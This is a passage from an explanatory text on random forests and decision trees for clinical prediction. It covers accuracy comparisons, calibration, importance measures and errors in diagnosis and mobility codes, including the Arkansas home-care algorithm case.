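Young, Colantuoni and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Disposition Within 48 Hours of Hospital Admission*, applied this method to data from real patients. They wanted to predict early in a hospital stay whether a patient would go home or to a care facility, so that staff could begin arrangements sooner. Their data covered 805 admissions of 761 patients to two units at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 2017. The inputs were age, sex, race, a broad diagnosis group and a mobility score from 0 to 100. The mobility score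 came from nurses' routine ratings of six tasks, such as turning over in bed, and the team used each patient's lowest score from the first 48 hours.

The program chose splits by Gini impurity on 70% of the data and pruned the tree by cross-validation. Only mobility and age remained:

| Mobility score | Age | Prediction | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or more | Any | Home | 387 |
| 31 to 38 | Under 65 | Home | 144 |
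| 31 to 38 | 65 or over | Care facility | 109 |
| Under 31 | Any | Care facility | 165 |

On the other 30% of the data, the tree was correct for 73% of admissions. Always predicting "home" would have been correct about 61% of the time, since that is the share of all patients who went home. The tree's sensitivity for a care facility was 58% and its specificity was 84%. About 70% of the patients it flagged would therefore go to a facility, but it would miss about four in ten of the patients who went to one.

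Young and colleagues suggest that the missing cases depend on facts they did not have, such as how well the patient managed before the illness, who is at home to help, and the hospital's relationships with care facilities. A small difference between patients can also change the tree's prediction. With a mobility score of 35, the tree predicts "home" for a patient aged 64 and "care facility" for a patient aged 65.

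The great advantage of this tree is that a nurse can memorize it. But the exact questions in a learned tree depend on which patients are in the data. In the invented set, a slightly different group of 100 patients could easily reverse the order of stroke and preference, which would change every later question. A random forest reduces this instability by averaging the predictions of many trees.

### Growing a forest

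Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced the method in roughly the form developers still use. With the 100 invented patients, it works as follows.

1. The program draws 100 patients at random, putting each one back before the next draw. This is a bootstrap sample, in which some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. It grows a tree on that sample. Before every split it picks a random subset of the inputs, for example two of the three, and considers only those. Walking is then unavailable for the first split in a third of the trees, and most of these start with the stroke code.
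3. It keeps splitting until the leaves are small, and does not prune.
4. It repeats these steps several hundred times. A new patient goes through every tree, and the forest's probability is the average of the results.

A single draw has a 99/100 chance of missing a particular patient, so all 100 draws miss that patient with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The forest can be tested on these left-out patients. For each patient, the program averages the predictions of only the trees that did not train on that patient, about 183 in a forest of 500, and compares the result with the label. The share of wrong answers is the out-of-bag error. Breiman cites evidence that, with enough trees, it is as accurate as the error on a separate test set the size of the training set.

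The out-of-bag error can be too low, though. If one person has two admissions in the data, a tree may train on the first and be tested on the second. And if an input leaks the outcome, as the rehabilitation ward's arrival code did in the invented data, it does so for the left-out patients too.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose a hospital could collect its training data again and again, and trained a new tree each time. The trees would give somewhat different probabilities for the same patient. If the variance of those probabilities is σ² and the correlation between any two trees is ρ, the average of B trees has the variance

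ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

This formula comes from the chapter *Random Forests* in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of trees grows. The first term does not depend on the number of trees, so adding more trees cannot remove the errors that all the trees share.

If a single tree's probability typically varies by 20 percentage points (σ² = 0.04), the typical variation of the average is:

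| Correlation between trees | 1 tree | 10 trees | 100 trees | Unlimited trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 points | 14.8 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 points | 8.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

The average prediction of ten trees with a correlation of 0.1 varies less than that of any number of trees with a correlation of 0.5. The program therefore restricts the inputs at each split to make the trees less alike. The textbook gives 0.05 or lower as a typical correlation.

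Limiting each split to a few random inputs also makes each tree less accurate, because the best input is often unavailable. Breiman compared the error rates of the trees and the forest on simulated data with ten classes, 1,000 yes/no inputs and 1,000 training examples. When the program considered one random input per split, the average tree was wrong 80% of the time and the forest 10.7%. With ten inputs per split, the average tree was wrong 65% of the time and the forest 3.0%. The best possible model would have been wrong 1.0% of the time. The trees made different mistakes, so the correct class usually got the most votes.

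Averaging reduces only the part of the error that varies from one training sample to another. If the labels are wrong or an important fact is missing from the records, every tree has the same problem.

### The main settings

Adding trees does not make a forest overfit, that is, fit chance patterns in its training data and so predict less accurately for new patients. It only takes more time and memory. About 200 trees were enough in the textbook's example, a forest that identifies spam e-mail. A developer can watch the out-of-bag error and stop adding trees when it levels off.

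The number of inputs tried at each split matters more when the table has many columns. The usual starting point for predicting a category is the square root of the number of inputs. For the 578 inputs of the Computational Barthel Index Tool, that would be 24, so each input would be available at about 4% of splits. This is fine when many inputs carry some information. But if only two of 102 inputs matter, a split under the same rule has just a 19% chance of having either available. In the textbook's simulations, forests perform worse than boosted trees in such cases. A hospital with hundreds of rare codes and a few strong inputs should therefore try larger values.

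The minimum leaf size controls how far each tree grows. The default for predicting categories is one patient. According to the textbook, growing trees fully seldom reduces accuracy much. However, it can make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

### Rare labels and unreliable probabilities

Each leaf recommends its most common label, so a rare label may never be recommended. Oude Nijeweme-d'Hollosy, van Velsen and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of three machine learning models for self-referral decision support*, met this problem when they built a tool to advise people with low back pain whether to see a general practitioner (GP), see a physiotherapist or look after themselves. GPs and physiotherapists had judged the 1,288 fictional cases in the training data, and only 20 (2%) were labelled self-care. The team tried a single tree, a forest and boosted trees, and none correctly identified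 any of the self-care cases.

A developer can give the rare cases more weight in training or repeat them in the data. Both methods make the model flag more of these cases, but they also distort its probabilities. If 3% of patients return to hospital within 14 days and the developer reweights the data so that returns make up half, a patient whose true risk is 10% would get a probability of about 78%. If the screen shows the probability, it is usually better to leave the data as they are and lower the threshold for a flag.

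Forest probabilities can be wrong even without reweighting. Suppose every tree in a forest sorted the invented patients by walking and preference only. Of the 30 who need help and do not prefer home, 26 (87%) went to rehabilitation (R). R would have the majority in that leaf in nearly every bootstrap sample, so nearly all the trees would vote R and the forest's probability would be close to 100%. In the leaf where 9 of 20 patients (45%) went to rehabilitation, R would win in only about a third of the trees, so the forest's probability would be about 33%.

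Averaging the shares in the leaves instead of the votes corrects this example. But if the trees grow until every leaf contains only one label, each share is 0 or 1, and the average is the same as the vote. In that case, a larger minimum leaf size gives better probabilities.

The developer can also recalibrate the finished model, commonly by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's score in a separate group of patients. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, studied how well this works for models including logistic regression, boosted trees and tabular foundation models, but not random forests. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks already trained on a vast number of simulated tables. They take a hospital's table as a prompt and return risks for new patients without further training.

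Ebrahim used simulated patients, whose true risks are known, and found that good calibration needs a lot of data. When 10% or 30% of patients had the outcome, a stabilized form of logistic regression and two of the three foundation models came close to the true risks in 63% to 83% of samples of 3,000 patients. When only 3% had it, they came close in 35% to 50% of samples. In real data, every model was less well calibrated when applied to a population with a different outcome rate, and recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected this. But recalibration on a small local sample can make the probabilities worse, as it did when models trained on 500 simulated patients were recalibrated on only 100.

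### What variable importance shows

Developers often summarize a forest by how much each input contributes to its predictions. Impurity importance adds up the gains from every split on an input, weighted by the share of patients who reach the split. In the invented tree with three leaves, walking scores 0.18. Preference has a gain of 0.083, but only half of patients reach that question, so it scores 0.042. The stroke code scores zero, even though patients with a stroke went to rehabilitation more than twice as often as the others. Three quarters of stroke patients need help to walk, and the tree already splits on walking.

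To measure permutation importance, the program shuffles one column among the left-out patients, so that each has somebody else's value, and counts the extra errors. If we shuffle one column at a time for all 100 invented patients, the tree's errors rise on average from 18 to 39 for walking and to 30 for preference, and stay at 18 for stroke. Preference is therefore less than a quarter as important as walking by the impurity measure, but more than half as important by the permutation measure.

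Impurity importance favors inputs with many values. A yes/no input can divide the patients in only one way, while age or "days since diagnosis" offers a different division at each cut point, and one of them may look good by chance. In the invented data, a meaningless yes/no column would typically have a gain of about 0.002, but the best of 20 unrelated meaningless columns would reach about 0.02, close to the gain of 0.029 for preference at the first split. An input with dozens of cut points has a similar advantage, though a smaller one per cut point because neighboring cuts divide the patients almost identically. Permutation importance is less biased this way when the program calculates it on left-out patients, because a lucky cut point does not help predict their labels.

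Both importance measures are harder to interpret when inputs overlap. In Breiman's forest for diagnosing diabetes, one input was by far the most important. A forest with only that input had an error of 29.7%. Adding the second-ranked input reduced the error only to 29.4%, because the two carried much of the same information. Adding the third-ranked input reduced it to 26.4%. An importance ranking is therefore a poor guide to which inputs a hospital can stop collecting.

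### Shapley values

Shapley values explain a single prediction by giving each input a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. For a patient who needs help to walk and does not prefer home, the tree's probability of rehabilitation is 87%. The average for all patients is 40%, so the inputs' shares add up to 47 percentage points.

If we first learn that the patient needs help walking, the average prediction rises from 40% to 70%, so walking adds 30 points, and preference then adds the remaining 17. If we learn the preference first, the average rises from 40% to 56%, so preference adds 16 points, and walking then adds 31. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders, which is about 30 points for walking and about 16 for preference.

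The result depends on how the program treats the inputs it has not yet revealed. Here we averaged over patients who share the known value. Another common method, which fills in the unknown values at random from all patients, would give walking 32 points and preference 15. With the first method, an input that the tree never uses can still get some credit if it is correlated with one that the tree uses.

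Shapley values also describe only the model they are computed from. In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) averaged them over patients to rank the inputs for predicting cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease. TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, performed similarly to the established models overall, but typically shared only about 7 to 10 of its 20 most important inputs with each of them.

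A forest can also be reduced to a set of rules short enough to read. Müller and Lió extract the rules from a forest that predicts Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, then discard most of them. They score each rule by its length, its performance and whether it contains inputs that the doctor prefers. In one case, which should not be taken as typical, they kept 0.5% of the original rules without losing performance. However, they scored the rules on the training data.

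None of these methods shows whether changing an input would change a patient's outcome. Impurity importance measures how well an input sorted the training patients. A high permutation importance means that the model makes more errors without correct values of the input, which can happen even if the input is only a sign of something else. Shapley values also don't show what the model would predict if one input changed. Preference contributes about 16 points to the prediction above, but if the patient preferred home, the tree's probability would fall 42 points, from 87% to 45%.

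In the invented data, the high importance of walking reflects only how the doctors chose. It is not evidence that patients who need help to walk recover better on a rehabilitation ward.

### Do forests beat the alternatives?

Forests usually predict better than single trees. The forest made fewer errors on all 19 data sets in Breiman's main comparison. On the diabetes data, for example, its error rate was 24%, against 33% for a single tree. But his single trees came from the forest, unpruned and with restricted inputs, so they were weaker than a carefully pruned tree would be. The Computational Barthel Index Tool gives a fairer comparison, in which the forest also clearly outperformed a single tree.

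The low back pain project is an early example of a forest that was no more accurate than a single tree. On fictional cases like those in training, the single tree was correct 70% of the time, the forest 69% and boosted trees 72%. Oude Nijeweme-d'Hollosy and colleagues then tested the models on 38 real patients. The single tree and the boosted trees were each correct for 71% of them, and the forest for only 53%. The fictional cases contained many warning signs, and the most common advice for them was to see a GP. For the real patients, professionals recommended a GP in 4 cases and a physiotherapist in 30, while the forest recommended a GP in 20.

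With so few patients, the forest's true accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 69%, so the study does not prove that it was worse than the single tree. A program that always recommended a physiotherapist would have been correct for 79% of patients, more than any of the three models. The mismatch between the training cases and the real patients mattered more than the type of model. The single tree used only four of the 15 inputs, and the patient's preference was not one of them.

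Logistic regression is often as good as a random forest. *Artificial intelligence-driven triage in emergency departments* (Akan, Kucuk and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 510 patients from a Turkish hospital, with 170 at each of three levels of urgency. Logistic regression was correct for 90.2% of patients (95% confidence interval 87.3% to 92.5%), the forest for 89.8% (86.9% to 92.1%) and the single tree for 84.5% (81.1% to 87.4%). The forest had a slightly higher AUC than logistic regression (0.945 against 0.931), but their confidence intervals for accuracy overlap almost completely, so the data give no reason to prefer either model.

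Before training the models in that comparison, Akan and colleagues recoded the inputs with a tree-based filter, so the logistic regression worked with groups that trees had already found. It might have done worse with the original vital signs. The data also had equal numbers of patients at each urgency level, which makes the accuracy hard to generalize to a real emergency department, where the most urgent patients are a minority.

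Results from discharge planning are similar. In *Mobility Scores Help Predict Early Discharge Disposition in Hospitalized Patients*, Engels, Young and colleagues trained a forest on 34,432 admissions to Johns Hopkins Hospital and reached an AUC of 0.80, with mobility again the most important input. At a threshold of 25%, its sensitivity was 78% and its specificity 66%, compared with 58% and 84% for the small tree from the same hospital. The forest found more of the patients who needed a facility but also produced more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity add up to almost the same total for both models, 144 for the forest and 142 for the tree, although the groups of patients differed.

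In *Activity Measure for Postacute Care to Predict Discharge Destination After Surgery*, Rubin, Baccile and colleagues (2025) used logistic regression for the same task in 2,448 surgical patients, with the mobility score and a few routine facts as inputs. The regression had an AUC of 0.85, the same as a national machine-learning calculator that requires staff to enter 21 values. They report no separate test patients for the regression, so its AUC may be a little too high.

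Boosted trees generally have a small advantage over forests on larger data sets. Shaktah and colleagues compared twelve established models on twelve medical prediction tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients. Some form of boosted trees had the highest AUC in eleven tasks, and a random forest did in the other. Boosted trees also did better in the textbook's older examples, though it describes forests as simpler to train and tune.

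It is less clear whether tabular foundation models do even better. In Shaktah and colleagues' study, TabPFN beat the best established model in two of the twelve tasks and lost in the other ten, mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. Its median running time was 5.5 times as long. The comparison was somewhat unfair to TabPFN because it was compared with the best of twelve models, chosen for each task after the results were known. Shaktah and colleagues used TabPFN version 2.5, and newer versions exist.

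*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3, a neural network for tables, with XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. TabPFN-3 scored higher on small data sets for diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost scored higher on two databases of intensive-care patients (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759). In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, which covers eight real hospital data sets, TabPFN and CatBoost, another form of boosted trees, were both in the top group. Most other neural networks for tables were unstable, and some scored below simple baselines.

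Foundation models seem most promising when there are few patients. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* reports an AUC of 0.822 for the foundation model TabPFN, 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression on a small data set. But the forest's AUC varied by about 0.1 between rounds of cross-validation, more than its difference from either of the other two models.

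Logistic regression often performs almost as well as more complex models. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), the AUC of logistic regression was within 0.02 of TabPFN's on eight of nine medical tasks. The exception was a kidney data set, where TabPFN reached 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a hospital's data will show a small or large gap, so it makes sense to train logistic regression and boosted trees alongside any forest and compare all three on the same patients.

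For most hospitals, better inputs will probably help more than a different model. In the Computational Barthel Index Tool, adding the resident's earlier function scores improved the AUC about twice as much as replacing the single tree with a random forest.

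## Finding and limiting errors in the codes

A code can be wrong even if it reaches the record in time and is in the right column. The patient may never have had the disease, or may need more help to walk than the score indicates.

### How often the codes are wrong

*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that compared diagnosis codes with another source, most often the patient's full chart. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value have their usual meanings here, but they describe the code instead of a model's flag. The studies were too different to average, so the team gave the range covered by the middle half of them.

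| Measure | Middle half of the studies |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44% to 91% |
| Specificity | 90% to 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% to 91% |

In about a quarter of the studies, at least four in ten patients with the code did not have the disease. Low sensitivity mostly comes from codes that nobody entered, which is a missing-data problem.

Accuracy also depends on the disease. The middle half of the sensitivities ran from 70% to almost 100% for cancers, but from 18% to 94% for hormonal, nutritional and metabolic diseases, which only seven studies covered. Campbell and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for a study of the particular condition before using its code. They also rated the comparison source as a likely cause of bias in 45% of the studies, so some apparent coding errors may be errors in the comparison source.

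In *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026) found better results at UCLA Health, a large health system in Los Angeles. They checked 920 charts of patients with codes for 23 long-term conditions. On average, 90% of patients with at least one code for a condition had it. The lowest figure was 63%, for an overactive thyroid, and several conditions reached 100%. Each condition's figure comes from only about 20 charts, so the 75% for osteoporosis could be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

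Developers sometimes count a condition only if the patient has two codes for it. At UCLA, requiring two codes raised the average positive predictive value from 90% to 94% but excluded an average of 38% of patients. It helped most with substance use disorders, where positive predictive value rose from 75% to 100%. It made no difference for osteoporosis, perhaps because doctors repeated a mistaken diagnosis at the next visit.

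Error rates for mobility scores are much harder to find. The 280 studies cover only diagnosis codes, and a reviewer can't check a past mobility score against the chart unless someone recorded at the time how well the patient walked. A hospital that relies on mobility scores has to measure their accuracy itself.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors are slips, as when a nurse types 06 instead of 03. Copying data by hand adds more. Idaho's tool for setting home care budgets required assessors to score each person on a form and then enter the scores in a separate program. A judge found a "high likelihood of human error" in this arrangement, according to Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. The state also had no procedure for checking whether the budgets met people's needs.

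Many wrong diagnosis codes record conditions that doctors only suspected. Doctors at UCLA have to attach a diagnosis to every test they order, and no code means "under investigation", so a doctor who orders a bone scan may enter osteoporosis before anyone knows the result. If the scan shows only mild bone loss, the doctor has no specific code for it and may choose osteoporosis as the closest match. Kang and colleagues found both problems in the charts.

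A diagnosis can also stay on the problem list long after the patient has recovered. Patients notice some of these entries. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a review of earlier studies, reports that between about half and 80% of patients' requests for corrections to their records were approved.

Payment pushes errors in one direction, both for hospital coders and for the nursing home staff who fill in Section GG. Random slips partly cancel out over many patients, but these errors do not. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021) note in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* that UK family doctors' codes also count towards performance targets that affect their pay.

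Coders and hospitals also interpret the same definitions differently. The Guardian's *What happened when a 'wildly irrational' algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) reports that an assessor in Arkansas marked a man with two amputations as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. An assessor who thought the question was about walking would have given the opposite answer. If two wards disagree on this, the same entry in the model's table means different things for their patients.

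### What family doctors choose to code

A set of codes can mislead a model even if every code in it is correct. Kostopoulou and colleagues studied 34 UK family doctors, who each saw 12 actors playing patients. Each doctor used their usual record software for six of the patients and, for the other six, a program that suggested possible diagnoses and made symptoms easier to code. Five other doctors judged which symptoms, signs and risk factors were relevant to each diagnosis.

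| Average per consultation | Usual software | With decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recorded as codes | 2.2 | 12.4 |
| Facts recorded as free text | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Share of codes that fitted the doctor's own diagnosis | 78% | 65% |

With their usual software, the doctors entered no code or only one in most consultations, and the codes they did enter mainly supported their diagnosis. This may be partly because entering a code takes about 30 seconds. Most doctors also write their notes after the consultation, when they are more likely to remember the facts that fit their conclusion. The study cannot separate these explanations from a third, that the suggested diagnoses led doctors to ask more questions.

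Selective coding can make a useless symptom look informative. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with anemia are tired, and so are 40 of 100 patients without it. If doctors code tiredness in 30 of the 40 tired patients with anemia but in only 10 of the 40 tired patients without it, the code appears three times as often in the anemia group. A tree trained on these codes would use tiredness as a sign of anemia, although it is equally common in both groups. In live use, the model would partly repeat a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

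Making codes easier to enter reduces this bias but can introduce new errors. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* describes a program that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnosis codes. Half of the 12 clinicians who answered a survey found it very or moderately useful, and some said it prompted them to add conditions they would normally leave out. It also made false suggestions, which a busy doctor might accept.

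### Entries that avoid an alert

People may enter a wrong value because the right one would trigger a warning. Gupta and Raja (2014), in *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, measured how often this might happen at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Emergency clinicians used rule-based software to order CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lung. They had to enter the result of a blood test called D-dimer, and if the result was normal and the patient's risk was low, the software advised against the scan. The researchers could compare the results clinicians entered with the laboratory's own records.

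Of 1,296 patients with such orders in 2011, 1,175 (90.7%) had accurate test values. For 55 patients (4.2%), the clinician entered a wrong value that avoided an alert. The other 66 errors had no effect on the order.

Ridley breaks down the 55 cases in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*. In 40, clinicians stated that nobody had ordered the test, although the laboratory had returned a normal result. In the other 15, they entered a raised value when the result was normal. Clinicians later cancelled 21 of the scans, and the remaining 34 showed no clot.

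The researchers did not examine motives. A doctor who didn't know a colleague had ordered the test would make the same entry as one who wanted to get around the software. The 4.2% is therefore an upper estimate of deliberate evasion through these entries at one hospital.

When a model is trained on such entries, the pattern of the errors matters more than the motive for them. The wrong values all belong to patients whose doctors ordered a scan despite a normal result, so the errors are linked to the decision to scan. The simplest remedy is to copy the test result directly from the laboratory system, but mobility scores have no laboratory record. If discharge software warned doctors whenever they sent home a patient with a score of 04 or below, some staff might begin to enter 05 instead.

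### Software errors and the Arkansas home care case

Even when staff enter the right code, the software may convert it to the wrong input. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. The alert stopped working when another system changed its internal identifier for the drug.

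Such failures seem to be common. In a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, according to Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*. Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reports that in the same survey, 62% named changes to codes or data fields as a cause. The sample is small, and the survey covered all kinds of decision support, not just tree models.

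In Arkansas, a mistake of this kind affected hundreds of people who depended on home care. The state's ARChoices program pays for helpers so that people with severe disabilities can stay out of nursing homes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began setting the hours with a classification system called Resource Utilization Groups, which allocated care rather than advising a clinician.

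Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide from the lawyers who sued the state, explains that nurses still asked each person more than 280 questions but could no longer choose the hours of care. The software sorted people into 23 groups and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article for The Verge, Lecher (2018) reports that only about 60 of the answers counted. The rules worked like a flowchart, so the system was in effect a hand-written decision tree. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

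Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his weekly hours cut from 56 to 32 although his condition had not changed. Legal Aid of Arkansas cites a state review from May 2016 that found cuts for 47% of the people in the program, or about 4,000. The state said many others gained hours. Most of these changes resulted from the rules and hours the state had chosen, not from coding mistakes.

The first sign of a software mistake came in October 2016, at a federal trial over the care hours of Ethel Jacobs, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A lawyer asked Brant Fries, who had designed the classification system, to work out her group from her assessment, and his result differed from the software's. The state admitted that it had used the wrong calculation and restored her hours.

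The software company had installed a version of the rules that ignored diabetes. A separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy, discovered later, produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours. The company's president told Lecher that the cerebral palsy problem was the company's error, but that it had believed the version without diabetes was the right one. Fries estimated that omitting diabetes had harmed about 19% of the people in the program. He said that the omission was not an error and that the choice between the two versions was very marginal, though he considered the version that included diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas. New York also used the version without diabetes. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) describes both problems as inadvertent.

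Checking the nurses' answers against medical charts would not have revealed either problem, because the answers could be correct. Appeals did not reveal them either. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm, so they could not have noticed a wrong result.

The nurses' assessments were also in dispute. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that some people's scores varied wildly from one assessment to the next although their condition had not changed. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens. Neither statement gives an error rate for Arkansas. Measuring one would require two nurses to assess the same people independently.

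The courts ruled mainly on how the state had informed people, not on the system's accuracy. In the federal case, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, Marshall (2016) decided for Jacobs on her notice claims and against her on the claim that the program lacked clear standards. In May 2018 a state judge barred the system until the state had adopted it with proper public notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state then passed an emergency rule and kept using the system, which the state's Supreme Court later accepted. Arkansas moved to a new system in 2019.

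A similar dispute began more recently in Nebraska over an assessment tool from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas rules. *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* (Reyes, 2026) reports that a contractor is reviewing the tool. Advocates have asked the governor to pause funding cuts until the review is finished, according to *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts* (Gonzalez, 2026). It is unclear from the complaints alone whether the assessments, the software or the funding levels are at fault.

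### How a wrong code affects a tree

In training, random errors make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 10% of the 100 invented patients, chosen at random, have the wrong walking code. On average, the group with the code "needs help" then contains 45 patients who need help and 5 who do not. The share sent to rehabilitation falls from 70% to 64% in this group and rises from 10% to 16% in the other. The gain from the walking question drops from 0.18 to 0.115.

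There is a short formula for this loss. If a share *f* of the codes is wrong, and the two groups are the same size, then

new gain = old gain × (1 − 2*f*)²

With *f* = 0.1, the gain is 0.18 × 0.64 = 0.115. Walking is still the best first question, since the stroke code's gain is 0.053. The stroke code would replace it only if more than about 23% of the walking codes were wrong.

In live use, an error affects one patient and can reverse the advice. For a patient who needs help and does not prefer home, the tree gives a probability of 0.87 and recommends rehabilitation. If a nurse enters 06 instead of 03, the patient moves to the leaf for people who walk without help, where the probability is 0.10 and the tree recommends home.

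Errors in training and errors in live use also interact. The next table shows what a tree that splits only on walking would predict for patients coded "needs help", and how many of these patients a doctor would send to rehabilitation.

| Walking codes in training | Walking codes in live use | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | All correct | 70% | 70% |
| 10% wrong | All correct | 64% | 70% |
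| All correct | 10% wrong | 70% | 64% |
| 10% wrong | 10% wrong | 64% | 64% |

If the error rate is the same in the training data and in everyday use, the tree's probabilities are right on average, although it distinguishes patients less well. If a team cleans its training data by hand but leaves the everyday records as they are, the tree becomes overconfident. The team should therefore improve the way staff enter codes on the wards, or at least test the tree on codes as they normally arrive.

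### What a forest can and cannot correct

A forest reduces the effect of random errors in the training data. A single tree that grows until its leaves are tiny may put one miscoded patient alone in a leaf, and new patients who reach that leaf get the wrong answer. In a forest, about 37% of the trees are trained without that patient, and the others often group the patient with different people, so the average prediction depends much less on any one record.

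In live use, a forest reduces the effect of a wrong code only if other inputs contain some of the same information. Suppose 300 of 500 trees use today's walking score, while the other 200 use last week's score and an order for a walking frame. With correct codes, every tree gives a patient a probability of 0.87. If today's score is wrong, the 300 trees give 0.10 and the 200 still give 0.87, so the forest's probability is 0.41. The recommendation still changes, but the probability shows that the case is uncertain. A forest with only the three invented inputs would have no substitute for the walking score, so its probability would fall almost as far as the single tree's.

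A systematic error is different because it is in every tree's training data. For example, 10 of the 50 patients who need help might have been on a ward where nurses record anyone with a walking frame as independent, even if a helper has to steady them. If these ten are typical, seven of them went to rehabilitation. The training data then contain 60 patients recorded as walking alone, 12 of whom (20%) went to rehabilitation. The next patient with a frame on that ward therefore gets a probability of about 20%, when the correct figure is 70%.

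Training more trees would not change this. Adding the ward as an input might help, since the trees could then learn that the code means something different there. But it is better to fix the definition, because the trees would need many patients from that ward to learn the difference, and the advice would become wrong again as soon as the nurses corrected their habit.

### Checking a sample of charts

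The most direct check is to compare codes with charts. Kang and colleagues used a procedure that a hospital can copy:

1. Write down in advance what evidence confirms each condition.
2. Draw random samples of patients with the code, and a separate sample without it.
3. Look at test results, scans and prescriptions before reading the doctors' notes.
4. Have two people review at least some of the charts independently, and ask a physician to settle disagreements.

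The precision of the check depends on the sample size. If 90 of 100 sampled codes are correct, the true share is probably between 83% and 94%. A sample of 20 is enough to reveal a very bad code but not to choose between two fairly good ones. Inputs near the top of the tree should have the largest samples.

A hospital can also select suspicious charts for review. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* cites a trial that used a risk score based on conflicting diagnoses, return visits, unexpected care and deaths. Reviewers found missed chances to make the right diagnosis in 54% of patients with a positive score and 4% of the others. Such selection saves time, but a changed diagnosis may reflect a changing illness, and the hospital still needs a random sample to measure the error rate for all patients.

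### Comparing coders and sites

For mobility, two nurses should watch the same patient at the same time and score the patient separately. The share of patients on whom they agree can be misleading, because two people agree on many patients by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each nurse says that half of the patients need help, and they agree on 90 of 100. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.80. Suppose instead that two coders each find a rare condition in 5 of 100 patients, but only one patient is on both lists. They still agree on 92 patients, because neither finds it in 91. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. The reviewers at UCLA had an average kappa of 0.96.

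Two nurses can reach a high kappa and still score patients wrongly, for example if both treat wheelchair users as fully mobile. The comparison should therefore include a few patients whom a physiotherapist has already scored.

Comparing code frequencies can reveal differences between sites without anyone opening a chart. If one ward records "needs help" for 50 of 100 patients and a similar ward for 30 of 100, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may still reflect real differences between the patients. Comparing their ages, diagnoses and physiotherapy orders shows whether that is plausible, and reviewing a few charts from each ward can usually confirm whether the patients or the coding differ.

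### Testing the software

A program can search every record for impossible or doubtful combinations, such as a pregnancy code for a man of 80 or a patient who walks independently but needs two helpers to get out of bed. Some flagged records will turn out to be correct. In Arkansas, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person had no feet. The search also misses errors that look plausible, such as an 06 for a stroke patient who should be coded 03.

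The developer needs test patients whose correct results somebody has worked out by hand to check the conversion from codes to inputs. The set should include pairs who differ in only one code. In Arkansas, two test patients who were identical except for diabetes would have shown that the installed version ignored the disease. The state would then have known about the omission, whether it was a mistake or a choice, before cutting anyone's hours.

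Developers should test the code on real patients after testing it on invented ones. *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools* reports tests of three rule-based tools on 50 patients each. One missed 2 of the 20 patients who qualified for its advice. Another made no errors, but 50 correct results in a row are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

The developer can also change codes on purpose and run the model again, to find out which errors matter. For the invented tree with three leaves, reversing one input at a time for each patient has these effects:

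| Input reversed | Recommendations that change |
|---|---|
| Needs help to walk | 50 of 100 |
| Prefers home | 50 of 100 |
| Stroke code present | 0 of 100 |

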